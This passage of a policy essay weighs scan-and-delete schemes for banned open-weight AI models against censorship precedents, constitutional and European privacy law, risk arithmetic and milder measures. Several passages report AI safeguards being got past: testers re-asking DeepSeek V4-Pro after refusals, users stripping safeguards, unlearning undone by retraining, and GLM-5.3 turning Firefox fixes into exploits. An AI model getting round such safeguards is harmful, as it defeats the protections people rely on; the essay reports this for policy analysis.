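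Green Dam and the Xinjiang apps do not show that a government with a narrow aim would gradually widen it, because both governments wanted broad censorship and gave a narrower reason for it. The first version of Green Dam that the Michigan researchers examined had political phrases in its lists, and Xinjiang's police were already punishing peaceful religious expression. The cases do show that a stated purpose does not limit what a scanner looks for.

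A British case is better evidence, although it concerned a filter on an internet provider's network rather than software on customers' computers. BT, the country's largest provider, had built a system called Cleanfeed to block websites showing child abuse. In July 2011 six film studios persuaded a High Court judge to order BT to use it against Newzbin2, a site with links to pirated films. It was the first order of its kind under British copyright law, according to Out-Law's *High Court forces BT to block links to pirate site*. The European Audiovisual Observatory says the studios had already won an injunction against an earlier version of the site, which then moved abroad.

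Building a scanner does not make wider use inevitable. China's government gave up on making Green Dam compulsory for home PCs after its promoters claimed to have installed it on millions of them. The detectors in colour copiers still look for banknotes. Britain's new border check uses much the same technique as Xinjiang's app, but officers need reasonable suspicion and the list contains only child abuse images. The power is too new to know whether its scope will stay the same. Constitutional rights can also stop an expansion. Colorado dropped a proposal to punish possession of gun designs because of free-speech concerns, according to EFF's *Stop New York's Attack on 3D Printing* (2026).

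There is stronger evidence that governments keep their lists of banned material secret. Outsiders learned what Green Dam banned by breaking its scrambling, and what Xinjiang's police were looking for from a leak. Democracies keep lists secret too. Child-protection bodies cannot publish abuse images, and New York's law on 3D printers forbids public release of its library of gun designs.

Xinjiang's list also shows how easily entries accumulate. In 2019 The New York Times extracted 73,314 hashes from the border app. Human Rights Watch compared them with the police list from March 2018 and concluded that police had added more than 21,000 files in about a year. Only 29 of the 2018 entries were missing from the app. Developers can add new kinds of file just as easily. Jingwang Weishi's code lists the 19 file types it searched for in a single line, so a similar scanner for AI models could start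 looking for PDFs after a change of a few characters.

But the law can make adding a target difficult even when the software makes it easy. BT had consistently said copyright owners should go to court, and the studios had to prove their case to a judge, according to eWeek's *Hollywood Wins Court Order to Force BT to Block Pirate Site Newzbin2*.

Pressure to widen a scanner can begin before anyone has built it. Abelson and colleagues point out that European governments were discussing scanning for terrorism and organised crime, as well as child abuse, in 2020, a year before Apple published its scanner design. By December 2026 the EU had still not required any scanning on phones, so this pressure alone has not been enough to make scanning compulsory.

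### What could put a model on the list

A government could put a model on the banned list because of the text it produces. The standard that Xinjiang's police applied to videos and recordings would cover a chatbot that recited the Quran or described the Tiananmen protests, and most general chatbots can do both. Banning a model also censors more than banning a document, because it removes everything else the model can do.

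A government could ban a model for its country of origin alone. The disputes over Chinese models in 2025 and 2026 show what reasons it might give, although they concerned companies and hosts, and nobody in them proposed searching home computers. In 2025, according to The Week's *AI*, officials considered an executive order that would have let American firms host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. In 2026 they also complained that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of an American model.

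Neither reason strongly justifies deleting a copy from somebody's laptop. A local model can run without sending its user's data to China, and unfair copying commercially harms the company whose model was copied. Diplomacy also affected the decisions, as when the Trump administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek. If a blocklist worked the same way, whether owners kept their files could depend on the state of trade talks.

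A ban might also benefit companies that compete with the free Chinese models, such as OpenAI, which sells closed models. OpenAI's Dean Ball described the Chinese approach as "full AI communism" because it treats AI as public infrastructure and not as a product for sale. A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies told the administration that restrictions would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading. Suhail Doshi, a start-up founder, said regulation would be "great for Anthropic", although Anthropic's chief executive has opposed a general ban. The security concerns could still be valid, but whoever controlled the blocklist would hear from companies with money at stake, as the High Court did from the film studios.

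### Safeguards for the list

Supporters can reply that a democracy would run a scanner under rules that China and North Korea never accepted. Five such rules would each weaken a different part of the argument.

**A statute limited to named harms** would make it harder to add new categories of banned models, because anybody who wanted one would have to persuade the legislature in public. This protection depends on tight wording. China's counterterrorism law defines terrorism and extremism so vaguely that, according to Human Rights Watch, the authorities can use it against people with no violent intent. A law against models adapted to produce child abuse images would leave officials much less discretion than one against models that threaten national security.

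**A published list** would end the secrecy if it identified each entry. Cure53's experience shows that hashes alone are not enough. A government could give each banned model's name and maker and the reason for listing it. This would be easier than for abuse images, since most open-weight models have been on public websites.

**Independent auditors** could check whatever a government would not publish. Abelson and colleagues argue that auditors must be able to examine the targeted material itself, with legal protection if it is illegal to possess. Auditors would also have to check every update. Green Dam's makers changed what it blocked about a day after the Michigan researchers published their first analysis, so a single inspection would soon have been out of date.

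Requiring judicial approval would make it harder to add each entry to the list. One order could cover a model and its repackaged copies, which would spare the courts thousands of applications. But judges can only apply the law as it stands, and in the Newzbin2 case a judge approved the wider use. Unlike a search warrant, approval of an entry would also authorise a check of every computer in the country, so this safeguard would not satisfy Abelson and colleagues.

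**Expiry dates** would counter the tendency of lists to grow. Xinjiang's police removed almost nothing from their list, but a model's entry could lapse after two years unless somebody justified it again. The whole scheme could expire too, although when the EU's temporary law on scanning messages lapsed, a replacement followed within months. The software would also have to be removed from people's computers, or a later government could switch it back on.

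These rules would bind only the government that adopted them. Microsoft and Apple sell the same operating systems in many countries, and once their software could delete listed models for Britain or the United States, other governments could demand the same service with their own lists. China has already made app stores remove a Quran app used by millions around the world. The companies could refuse to offer the scanner elsewhere, but they could no longer say they had no such tool.

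## What would the law allow?

No court has ruled on a search for AI models, so lawyers would have to argue from cases about e-mail, drugs, obscene films and guns. Those cases suggest that police with a warrant could probably remove a banned model from one person's computer if possessing it were a crime. A law that made Microsoft and Apple scan every computer would probably fail in American and German courts. The cases also suggest that a company could choose to scan its customers' computers, but generally only with their consent.

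| Version | Main obstacle | How settled the obstacle is | What a government could reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police search one computer under a warrant | Possessing the model must first be a crime | Settled | A legislature can create the crime |
| A law orders a scan of every device | US: the ban on general searches. Europe: the right to privacy | Mostly settled, but no court has considered a scanner that reports nothing | The scan reveals only banned files and protects public safety |
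| A company scans by choice | US: the owner's agreement. EU: the consent rule | Clear in the EU; American courts disagree about small print | A legislature can make an exception |

### One computer, with a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. A judge may issue a warrant only on probable cause, which means good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe the place to search and the things to seize. The amendment was a reaction to general warrants, which had let British officials search any house they chose for smuggled goods or for writings that criticised the government. A warrant based on probable cause to look for one named model on one person's laptop would easily satisfy the amendment.

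No federal law makes it a crime to possess an AI model. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a judge issue a warrant for evidence of a crime, things people use to commit one, and items people possess illegally. So at present, agents could take a model only in connection with another offence, such as fraud. Congress could change that by banning possession, if the ban survived the free-speech objections.

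Rule 41 also limits remote searches. A federal judge can normally approve searches only within one district. Since December 2016, a judge can also approve a remote search elsewhere if someone has used technology to hide the computer's location, or if hackers have damaged computers in at least five districts. The second exception suits operations like the FBI's removal of PlugX. Neither exception covers an undamaged laptop at a known address, so agents would need a warrant from the local district, with probable cause for that laptop. The Justice Department requested the 2016 change and could request another, but a procedural rule cannot remove the need for probable cause.

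Agents who search remotely must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant. An owner can ask a court to order the return of property that agents took unlawfully. That right would be of little use after a deletion unless the agents had kept a copy of the model.

Germany sets a higher threshold. On 27 February 2008 its Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the intelligence service of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, secretly search computers over the internet. The court recognised a new constitutional right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer systems. The state may secretly enter a computer only if facts point to a concrete danger to something of paramount importance, such as a person's life or the existence of the state, and normally only with a judge's approval. In 2025 the court also barred police from using spy software to intercept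 messages when the suspected crime carries a maximum sentence of three years or less. German police could therefore remotely enforce a ban on possessing a model only if the offence carried heavy penalties or they had evidence of a serious danger. They could still seize a computer in person under the ordinary rules.

### Searches at the border

Travellers have less protection. British officers have had the power to scan their devices for child abuse images since 29 April 2026, when the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law. Even with grounds for suspicion, officers can use only technology that a minister has approved. The power covers only images, not models made to generate them, so officers could not use it to search for models unless Parliament amended it.

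A traveller who refuses the scan might still be found with a banned model. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, refusing without reasonable cause risks arrest and seizure of the device for a full forensic download, which may reveal other offences. Those could include possessing a child-abuse image generator, once that offence comes into force.

American border officers can look through a traveller's phone or laptop by hand without any suspicion. Their agency's policy requires reasonable suspicion, or a national security concern, before they connect equipment to copy or analyse the contents. Regional federal appeals courts disagree about whether the Constitution also requires suspicion for these forensic searches. The Eleventh Circuit ruled in 2018 that it does not, while the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2019 that officers need reasonable suspicion that the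 device holds digital contraband. A banned model would be digital contraband, so even the Ninth Circuit's rule would allow a forensic search when officers reasonably suspected that a traveller's device held one. Border powers would not cover a computer that stays at home.

### An order to scan every device

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and those who act for it, but not private companies acting alone, as Gray (2024) explains. A government could not avoid it by ordering Microsoft to do the search. In Skinner (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required private railways to test some workers for drugs and allowed them to test others. The government admitted that the compulsory tests made the railways its agents. The Court held that the optional tests did too, because the government had encouraged and taken part in them.

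The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) applied this reasoning to a search for abuse images. The internet company AOL had stopped an e-mail because one of its four attached pictures matched a hash on AOL's list. As the law requires, AOL reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened the e-mail and looked at all four pictures without a warrant. In an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, the court held that the center was part of the government, because Congress had given it duties and powers that no private person has and up to 75% of its budget came from federal funds. The court added that even if the center was private, it had acted as the government's agent. By the same reasoning, a company required by statute to scan computers would be the government's agent.

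A scan of everybody's computer would then look much like a general search. The closest recent case is Chatrie v. United States, in which police asked Google for data on phones that had been near a crime. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that such a request is a search and generally needs a warrant, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*. The Court left lower courts to decide whether a warrant that names a place and a time, but no suspect, is specific enough, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. An order to scan every computer would be much harder to defend, because it would not start from a particular crime.

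One serious reply a government could make is that a scanner which detects only banned files does not conduct a search in the constitutional sense. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that an officer who tested white powder for cocaine had not conducted a search, because the test could reveal only whether the powder was an illegal drug. The Court has treated a drug dog's sniff at a traffic stop the same way. A scanner that compared hashes and disclosed only exact matches would reveal just as little.

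This argument has two weaknesses. The Court ruled in 2012 that police who attached a tracking device to a car had searched it, partly because they had physically intruded on the owner's property. In 2013 it ruled that bringing a drug dog to a house's front porch was a search. A compulsory scanner would run on the owner's property, usually inside the home. The comparison with drug tests also works only if nobody may lawfully have the file. If researchers and security companies had exemptions, a match would sometimes reveal lawful possession.

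The government could also argue that public safety justifies searching without suspicion, an argument the Supreme Court accepted in Skinner. The Court held that the railways were acting for the government but upheld the drug tests as a reasonable way to prevent accidents. It has approved roadside checks for drunk drivers for similar reasons. But in 2000 it rejected roadblocks that Indianapolis police had set up to find drugs, because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. A scheme that deleted dangerous models without reporting matches to anyone would therefore have a better chance than one that sent them to the police. Even so, courts would have to approve a permanent search of nearly every home computer, which goes far beyond any exception they have allowed.

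In Europe, the main obstacle is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, the home and correspondence. A state may interfere with these only if a law permits it and the interference is necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights applied this test in Podchasov v. Russia, decided in February 2024. Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects, and Telegram replied that it could not do this without weakening encryption for all its users. The court held that requiring a company to weaken everyone's security to reach a few suspects was disproportionate.

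Podchasov concerned messages, and a model scanner need not touch encryption. But a compulsory scanner would also affect everyone in order to find a few people, and its deep access to every computer would create security risks. A government could reply that the same court allows some mass surveillance. In 2021 it ruled that the safeguards on Britain's bulk interception of communications were inadequate, but accepted that a state could run such a programme with better ones. A scanner that kept its results on the device might fare better than bulk interception, because officials would learn nothing about most people.

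The German court's 2008 ruling is a clearer obstacle, because a blanket scan would start with no evidence that any particular computer posed a danger. Germany could argue that the ruling concerned secret spying, whereas it would announce its scanner. But the right the court recognized protects a computer's integrity as well as its confidentiality, and a program that deletes files against the owner's wishes affects integrity.

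British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. If Parliament ordered a scan of every device, judges could declare that the law breached the Convention, but it would remain in force until Parliament or ministers changed it. An owner could still take the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

### A company that scans by choice

American law requires online companies to report the child abuse images they know about, but not to look for them. The ruling that dismissed the lawsuit over iCloud also rests on this distinction. The Fourth Amendment does not apply when a company voluntarily searches its own servers, but courts disagree about what the police may do with the results.

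In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four e-mail attachments with images that its staff had seen before. Nobody at Google opened the attachments, but a police agent did so without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants for Luke Wilson's e-mail account and home. Police may normally repeat a private person's search if they go no further. The court held that the agent had gone further, because he saw what no Google employee had seen in Wilson's files, and it overturned the conviction. A California state court had already upheld the same search.

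Some appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, had compared a file's hash with the label on a film box, which does not entitle police to watch the film. In *United States v. Brillhart*, decided on 9 July 2026, the Eleventh Circuit rejected that comparison and ruled the other way, because a program computes the hash from the whole file. It cited an estimate that two different files have about a one in nine quintillion chance of sharing a hash. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits agree with the Eleventh, while the Second and Fourth agree with the Ninth.

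The practical difference between the two sides is small. Hall Approved's *United States v. Maher* reports that even the Second Circuit thought a match "may well have established probable cause" for a warrant. Courts can also admit evidence from an unlawful search. In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit ruled that people keep a right to privacy in files they store online, but it did not exclude the evidence against the defendant.

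For AI models, the type of match would matter more. The rulings that favour the police depend on near-certainty that two files are identical, which an exact hash provides. A fingerprint that matches altered copies gives only a similarity score, and nobody has shown that its error rate is nearly as low as that of an exact hash. A court would probably treat a fingerprint match as a reason to apply for a warrant, not as a substitute for one.

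All these cases also involved files that customers had put on a company's servers, under terms that warned them about illegal material. The Bloomberg Law report *Dropbox Fine Print Consent Dooms Child Porn Conviction Challenge* (2026) describes a man who lost his appeal in the Seventh Circuit in May, and notes that appeals courts disagree on whether small print counts as consent to a search. The court was sceptical of his other argument, that Dropbox was acting for the government when it reported him to the National Center, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026).

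A company that scanned files on its customers' own computers would have a weaker claim that they had agreed to it than one that scanned files they had uploaded. American law makes it a crime to deliberately damage data on someone's computer without authorisation. A company would argue that customers had authorised the deletion when they accepted its licence. Sony BMG's customers had a licence agreement too, but the company still settled with the Federal Trade Commission. The argument would be much stronger if the company gave customers clear notice and a real choice.

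If a government threatened to regulate Microsoft unless it scanned for models on a list written by officials, a court could find that the government's encouragement and participation made Microsoft its agent, as they did the railways in Skinner. In a 2024 case involving the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court also held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on their behalf. Courts would have to decide whether the government had persuaded the company or coerced it.

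The European Union has a more direct rule in Article 5(3) of its ePrivacy Directive, best known for the cookie notices on websites. It forbids anyone to store information on a user's device, or read information already there, unless the user has agreed after a clear explanation. The rule protects the device, so it applies even to files that contain no personal information. It makes exceptions for transmitting a message and for what is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has asked for. Someone who installs antivirus software has asked it to search for malware, but hardly to delete a model they downloaded on purpose. A company would therefore have to ask for consent, and people with banned models would refuse. Britain kept an equivalent rule after leaving the EU.

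Governments could create an exception, since Article 15 of the directive lets member states restrict these rights by law to fight crime or protect national security. The EU has already made a temporary exception for voluntary scanning of messages, although that law suspends other parts of the directive, not the rule on reading devices. Any exception would still have to be proportionate. One that let companies scan without the owner's consent would raise the same privacy objections as a compulsory scan.

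### Is there a right to keep a model at home?

A warrant or a scan would be useless if the Constitution protected possession of the models. In Stanley v. Georgia (1969), police searching a man's house for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of obscene film in a desk drawer. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for possessing them, writing that a state has no business "telling a man, sitting alone in his own house, what books he may read".

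The Seventh Circuit applied that ruling to AI on 25 August 2026. Steven Anderegg had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make obscene pictures of children who did not exist. The court held that the government could not prosecute him for possessing them at home, according to Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The ruling did not affect the charges of producing and distributing the images and sending one to a minor, as Techlicious points out. One judge agreed that precedent required the result but asked the Supreme Court for new guidance given changes in technology, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026).

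Anderegg's case concerned pictures, not the model that made them, but it would complicate an American version of Britain's possession offence. A defendant could ask how the government can ban a tool for making pictures he may lawfully keep. Prosecutors could answer that the same model can produce pictures of real children, which Stanley does not protect. In 1990 the Supreme Court allowed states to ban home possession of child pornography made with real children.

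The right also does not cover receiving obscene material. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime pictures of children, as Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* reports. Most people get models by downloading them, so courts might uphold a ban on downloading models even if they struck down a ban on keeping them. Stanley also left governments free to ban drugs, guns and stolen goods, and expressly took no position on laws against holding information that could be used to harm the United States. A government would probably argue that a model that could help build a biological weapon is such information.

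### Are weights speech?

Around 2000, two American appeals courts, the Ninth and Sixth Circuits, ruled that computer source code, the version that programmers write and read, is a form of speech. Both cases involved academics who wanted to publish encryption programs despite export controls. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the Sixth Circuit's ruling stands. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting DeCSS, the program that decrypts DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed.

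Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because no person writes them and nobody can read them for their meaning. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that there is no general free-speech right to distribute them. It also reports the opposite view from a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which told the US Commerce Department that courts might find that export controls on published weights restrict speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines whether the First Amendment protects weights at all, a question no appeals court has decided.

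The reason for a ban might matter more than the label. Courts would probably review a ban on models that can break into computers as the Second Circuit reviewed the DeCSS order, because the ban targets what the models do. A ban on chatbots trained on one movement's writings would target ideas and almost certainly fail. Bans based on a model's country of origin would raise a harder question. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing, because the law burdened Americans' right to receive ideas. A government could reply that it was worried about security flaws in Chinese models, not their opinions, but it would need evidence of those flaws.

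If weights are speech, deleting them without a hearing would create another problem. In 1964 the Supreme Court ruled against a Kansas sheriff who had seized 1,715 paperbacks under a warrant, because no court had first heard arguments about whether the books were obscene. A scanner could delete every copy of a model in the country within days. A public hearing before each model is added to the blocklist, with its developer and users able to take part, would partly answer the objection.

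### Hearings and compensation

Even if weights are merely property, the government must normally give notice and a hearing before it destroys someone's possessions, except when the danger is urgent. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy poultry it considered spoiled without a hearing first, because the owner could sue for damages afterwards if the food turned out to be sound. A government could make the same argument for deleting a dangerous model, though that would be harder for a file that had sat on a disk for two years. Locking the file until the owner could appeal would largely avoid the dispute.

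The Fifth Amendment also requires payment when the government takes private property for public use. The closest recent example is the ban on bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In December 2018 the Trump administration classed bump stocks as machine guns and gave owners until March 2019 to destroy them or hand them in, without payment. Owners sued for compensation, but in 2021 the Federal Circuit ruled against them, reasoning that Congress had already banned machine guns, so owners had never had a right to keep them. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that bump stocks were not machine guns, which undercut that reasoning.

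Owners of a newly banned model would be in a stronger position than bump stock owners seemed to be in 2021, because no earlier law had made the model illegal. They could also cite a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, in a case about raisins, that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property. The government would reply that it was destroying a hazard, not acquiring anything for its own use. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1887, when it let Kansas close breweries without paying their owners.

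Compensation would usually be small, because it is based on market value and a free download has almost none. A company that had spent heavily on fine-tuning a model for its own business could claim much more. Compensation would not cover the computer itself, even if the owner had bought it to run the banned model, since the owner could still use it for other things.

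## Would deletion reduce the danger enough, and what are the alternatives?

Deleting most copies of a dangerous model would reduce the harm that casual users do, but it would do much less about the few people determined to misuse it, who would be the most likely to avoid the scanner. Supporters can reply that some harms are so large that even a small reduction in risk justifies a lot of intrusion. That is sound in principle, but tests have not shown that models that fit on home computers can help cause harm on that scale. The more capable open models mostly run on servers, where less intrusive measures can reach them.

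### The argument from catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most general case for intrusive prevention in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far are technologies that do good or a mixture of good and harm, but one day people may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example was an imaginary world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Among billions of people, a few would use one, and punishing them afterwards would not save their victims, so Bostrom thought such a world would need extremely effective prevention. He sketched a system in which everyone wears a device that records what they do, and warned that a tyrant could use it too. He did not claim that the hypothesis was true.

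Bostrom was writing about technology in general, but a model that could guide an untrained person through making a contagious weapon would come close to his black ball. A program that looks for one file is a mild measure compared with a recording device that everyone has to wear.

Supporters can also point out that a model's weights cannot be recalled once they are published. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way. Microsoft (2026) and its co-signatories, who oppose a ban, concede in the industry's letter defending open models that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that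 modified versions are hard to trace.

The third argument is about friction, the effort it takes to get a model. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, expects a ban to make dangerous models as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as anything else sold on the dark web. Opponents often object that only criminals would then have the banned models. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about guns, yet many governments have banned guns and made the public safer. He would enforce the ban at hosting sites and cloud companies, not on laptops, but supporters of deletion can extend his argument to people who already have a copy, since somebody who downloaded a stripped chatbot out of curiosity might not bother to replace it.

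The comparison with guns has a limit, because one surviving copy of a model can supply many people.

### What models on home computers can do

Image models provide the clearest evidence of harm from local AI. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images, according to Casper and colleagues, who cite the Internet Watch Foundation. Many image and video models have 10 billion weights or fewer, so they fit on a personal computer.

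The evidence on chatbots is less direct. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying language models that people were running with Ollama on computers open to the internet. In about a quarter of cases they could read the system prompt, the standing instructions for how a model behaves. They judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax in January 2026. They also found hundreds of cases where someone had explicitly removed the safeguards. These figures do not measure how much harm anyone did, and a computer open to the internet is not a typical laptop. The study also shows that criminals can take over other people's models and use them for spam or fraud. Deleting models from careless owners' machines would help prevent this, but so would closing the connection to the internet.

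The most worrying evidence concerns hacking, but it comes from models far too large for a laptop. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. They performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. The simulated networks had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

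Safeguards did little to hinder the testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, they asked again. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. In October, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, used the newer GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 for each of six releases, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

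Models that fit on home computers are further behind the leading models than the best open models of any size are. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real gap might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. Epoch AI also estimated that the best open models were four months behind on average in the first months of 2026.

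In April 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that two models with about 30 billion weights, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, matched versions of OpenAI's eight-month-old GPT-5 on the company's general index. But the small models did much worse on a test of factual knowledge that penalises invented answers, scoring −42 and −45 against −10 for GPT-5. Such errors matter for weapons because an untrained person would not notice them. However, giving a model a textbook or a scientific paper can make up for much of what it does not know.

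An ordinary laptop is even more limited. In *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026), a programmer tested three sizes of Gemma 4 on a MacBook. The models handled routine jobs such as extracting data and writing short functions, but the smallest one got at most three of six text-matching patterns right. The programmer would check every answer on precise work before using it. The programmer did not test hacking or biology, but both require long sequences of precise steps.

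These limits may not last. The best open model that fits on a high-end MacBook with 128 GB of memory scored 4.7 times as high in May 2026 as the best one two years earlier, according to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. In November the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, which needs about 20 GB of memory. Xataka's *Hay un modelo de IA local que está causando furor* praises it but says it is not comparable to the leading closed models. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, in two closed models. If home computers stay up to a year behind, similar ability could reach them in early or mid-2027, but AISI cautions that its results do not show whether open models will repeat those jumps.

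### Ten million copies

Suppose ten million people each have one copy of a banned model on their computer. Scanners run on 95% of these computers and recognise 90% of the copies they check, so they delete 10 million × 0.95 × 0.90 = 8.55 million copies. Of the 1.45 million that remain, 500,000 are on computers without a scanner, and the other 950,000 are copies the scanners failed to recognise.

Both percentages are generous for a model that people often alter, and some owners would download a new copy. The larger problem is that people planning serious crimes would be more likely to keep their copies, because they have the most reason to encrypt the file, use Linux or keep a computer offline. Suppose 10,000 of the ten million owners mean serious harm. If scanners caught them as often as everybody else, 1,450 would still have the model. If nine in ten took precautions that worked, at least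 9,000 would still have it. The scheme would then have deleted about 85% of all copies but removed the model from at most 10% of the people it most needed to stop.

Deletion could still be worthwhile if the harm grows with the number of users. Many people who make fake sexual images of a classmate, for example, act on impulse and have no special skill. If ordinary users cause most of the harm, deleting 85% of copies might prevent much of it.

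A catastrophe is different, because one is enough. If each copy has an independent chance p of leading to a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one from n copies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies this to the ten million copies. The last column assumes that all the danger comes from determined people and that nine in ten of them keep their copies.

| Catastrophes expected in a year without deletion | Chance of at least one, no deletion | After deletion, if dangerous owners are caught as often as others | After deletion, if nine in ten dangerous owners keep the model |
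|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.14% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 63% | 13% | 59% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 77% | Over 99.9% |

These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real probabilities, but they show that a scanner this good would not be enough against the danger Bostrom described. Even if it caught dangerous owners as often as others, the result in the bottom row would still be disastrous. If those owners avoided it, the results would barely change in any row. The scanner would work best against common, smaller harms, for which searching everybody's computer is hardest to justify.

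### Less intrusive measures

| Measure | What it can stop | Who bears the burden | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Publication of a model that fails | Developers | Developers outside the law's reach |
| Staged release | Wide release of a model that proves dangerous in early use | Developers, and users who have to wait | Everything after full release |
| Safeguards that are hard to strip | Quick removal by unskilled people | Developers, and users if the model gets worse | People with skill and time |
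| Removal from hosting sites | Easy new downloads | Hosts and uploaders | Existing copies and private sharing |
| Export controls | Supply by companies that must obey them | Developers, hosts and foreign users | Misuse at home |
| Checks by cloud companies | Large models on rented computers | Cloud companies and their customers | Home computers and private servers |
| Warrants | Use by known suspects | Suspects | People the police do not know about |
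| Stronger defences | Some attacks, whichever model helped | Software makers, hospitals and other targets | Harms such as abuse images |
| Scan-and-delete scheme | Recognisable copies on ordinary computers | Every computer owner | People who avoid the scanner |

Before a dangerous model is released, a government can still keep it off every computer at once. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, made this point in its 2024 *Recommendations*. It suggested tracking how long open models take to match a new ability in closed ones, because officials have only that long to act. AISI's figures put this period at four to seven months for hacking.

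MacCarthy wants the government to test open models before release and ban those that fail. The Trump administration has a voluntary review for closed models, but it reportedly leaves out open ones. A common objection is that testing is pointless when anyone can strip the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can strip closed models' safeguards too. This does not really answer the objection, since a company can still monitor or withdraw a closed model. Casper and colleagues have a better answer: strip the safeguards during the test and see what the model can then do. To their knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open model whose developer had reported retraining it for harmful uses as a test before release.

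Releasing a model in stages gives a developer time to change its mind. It can start with selected testers, or run part of the model on its own servers and the rest on the customer's computer. Splitting the model this way makes it slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the part kept on the servers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, favour tiers of access that depend on how safe a developer has shown its model to be.

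Developers could make a published model less useful to criminals by filtering its training data. In some experiments, removing text about dangerous biology greatly reduced what a model knew about biological weapons. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss did not work. Filtering is also harder for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

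Developers can instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. They often report that their methods withstand thousands of rounds of harmful retraining, but outside testers have usually undone them within several hundred, according to Casper and colleagues. Even a method that withstands thousands of rounds may add only minutes of work and tens of dollars for someone trying to restore the knowledge. Like deletion, these methods would deter some casual users, but they wouldn't require anyone to search personal computers.

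The next alternative is to regulate distributors. One option NTIA listed was to bar platforms from offering restricted weights. Hugging Face already struggles to find every model that breaks its rules, but a missed model on a public site stays visible to researchers and journalists, who can report it.

Export controls divide the experts more. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare), thinks controls can still work after publication if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning controls that fail to achieve their aims and says the firms that provide access to models are often better placed to act. An article in Just Security warns that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access but do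 little about domestic misuse. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Beijing is considering its own export controls on such models.

Cloud companies could check whether customers were running a banned model. This would not find models on laptops, but many people rent computers to run the most capable open models, so it would help where a scan of home computers is weakest. It would miss organisations with their own servers and customers of foreign clouds, so MacCarthy wants the United States to seek China's cooperation. Cloud customers would lose some privacy, though the machines being checked would not belong to them.

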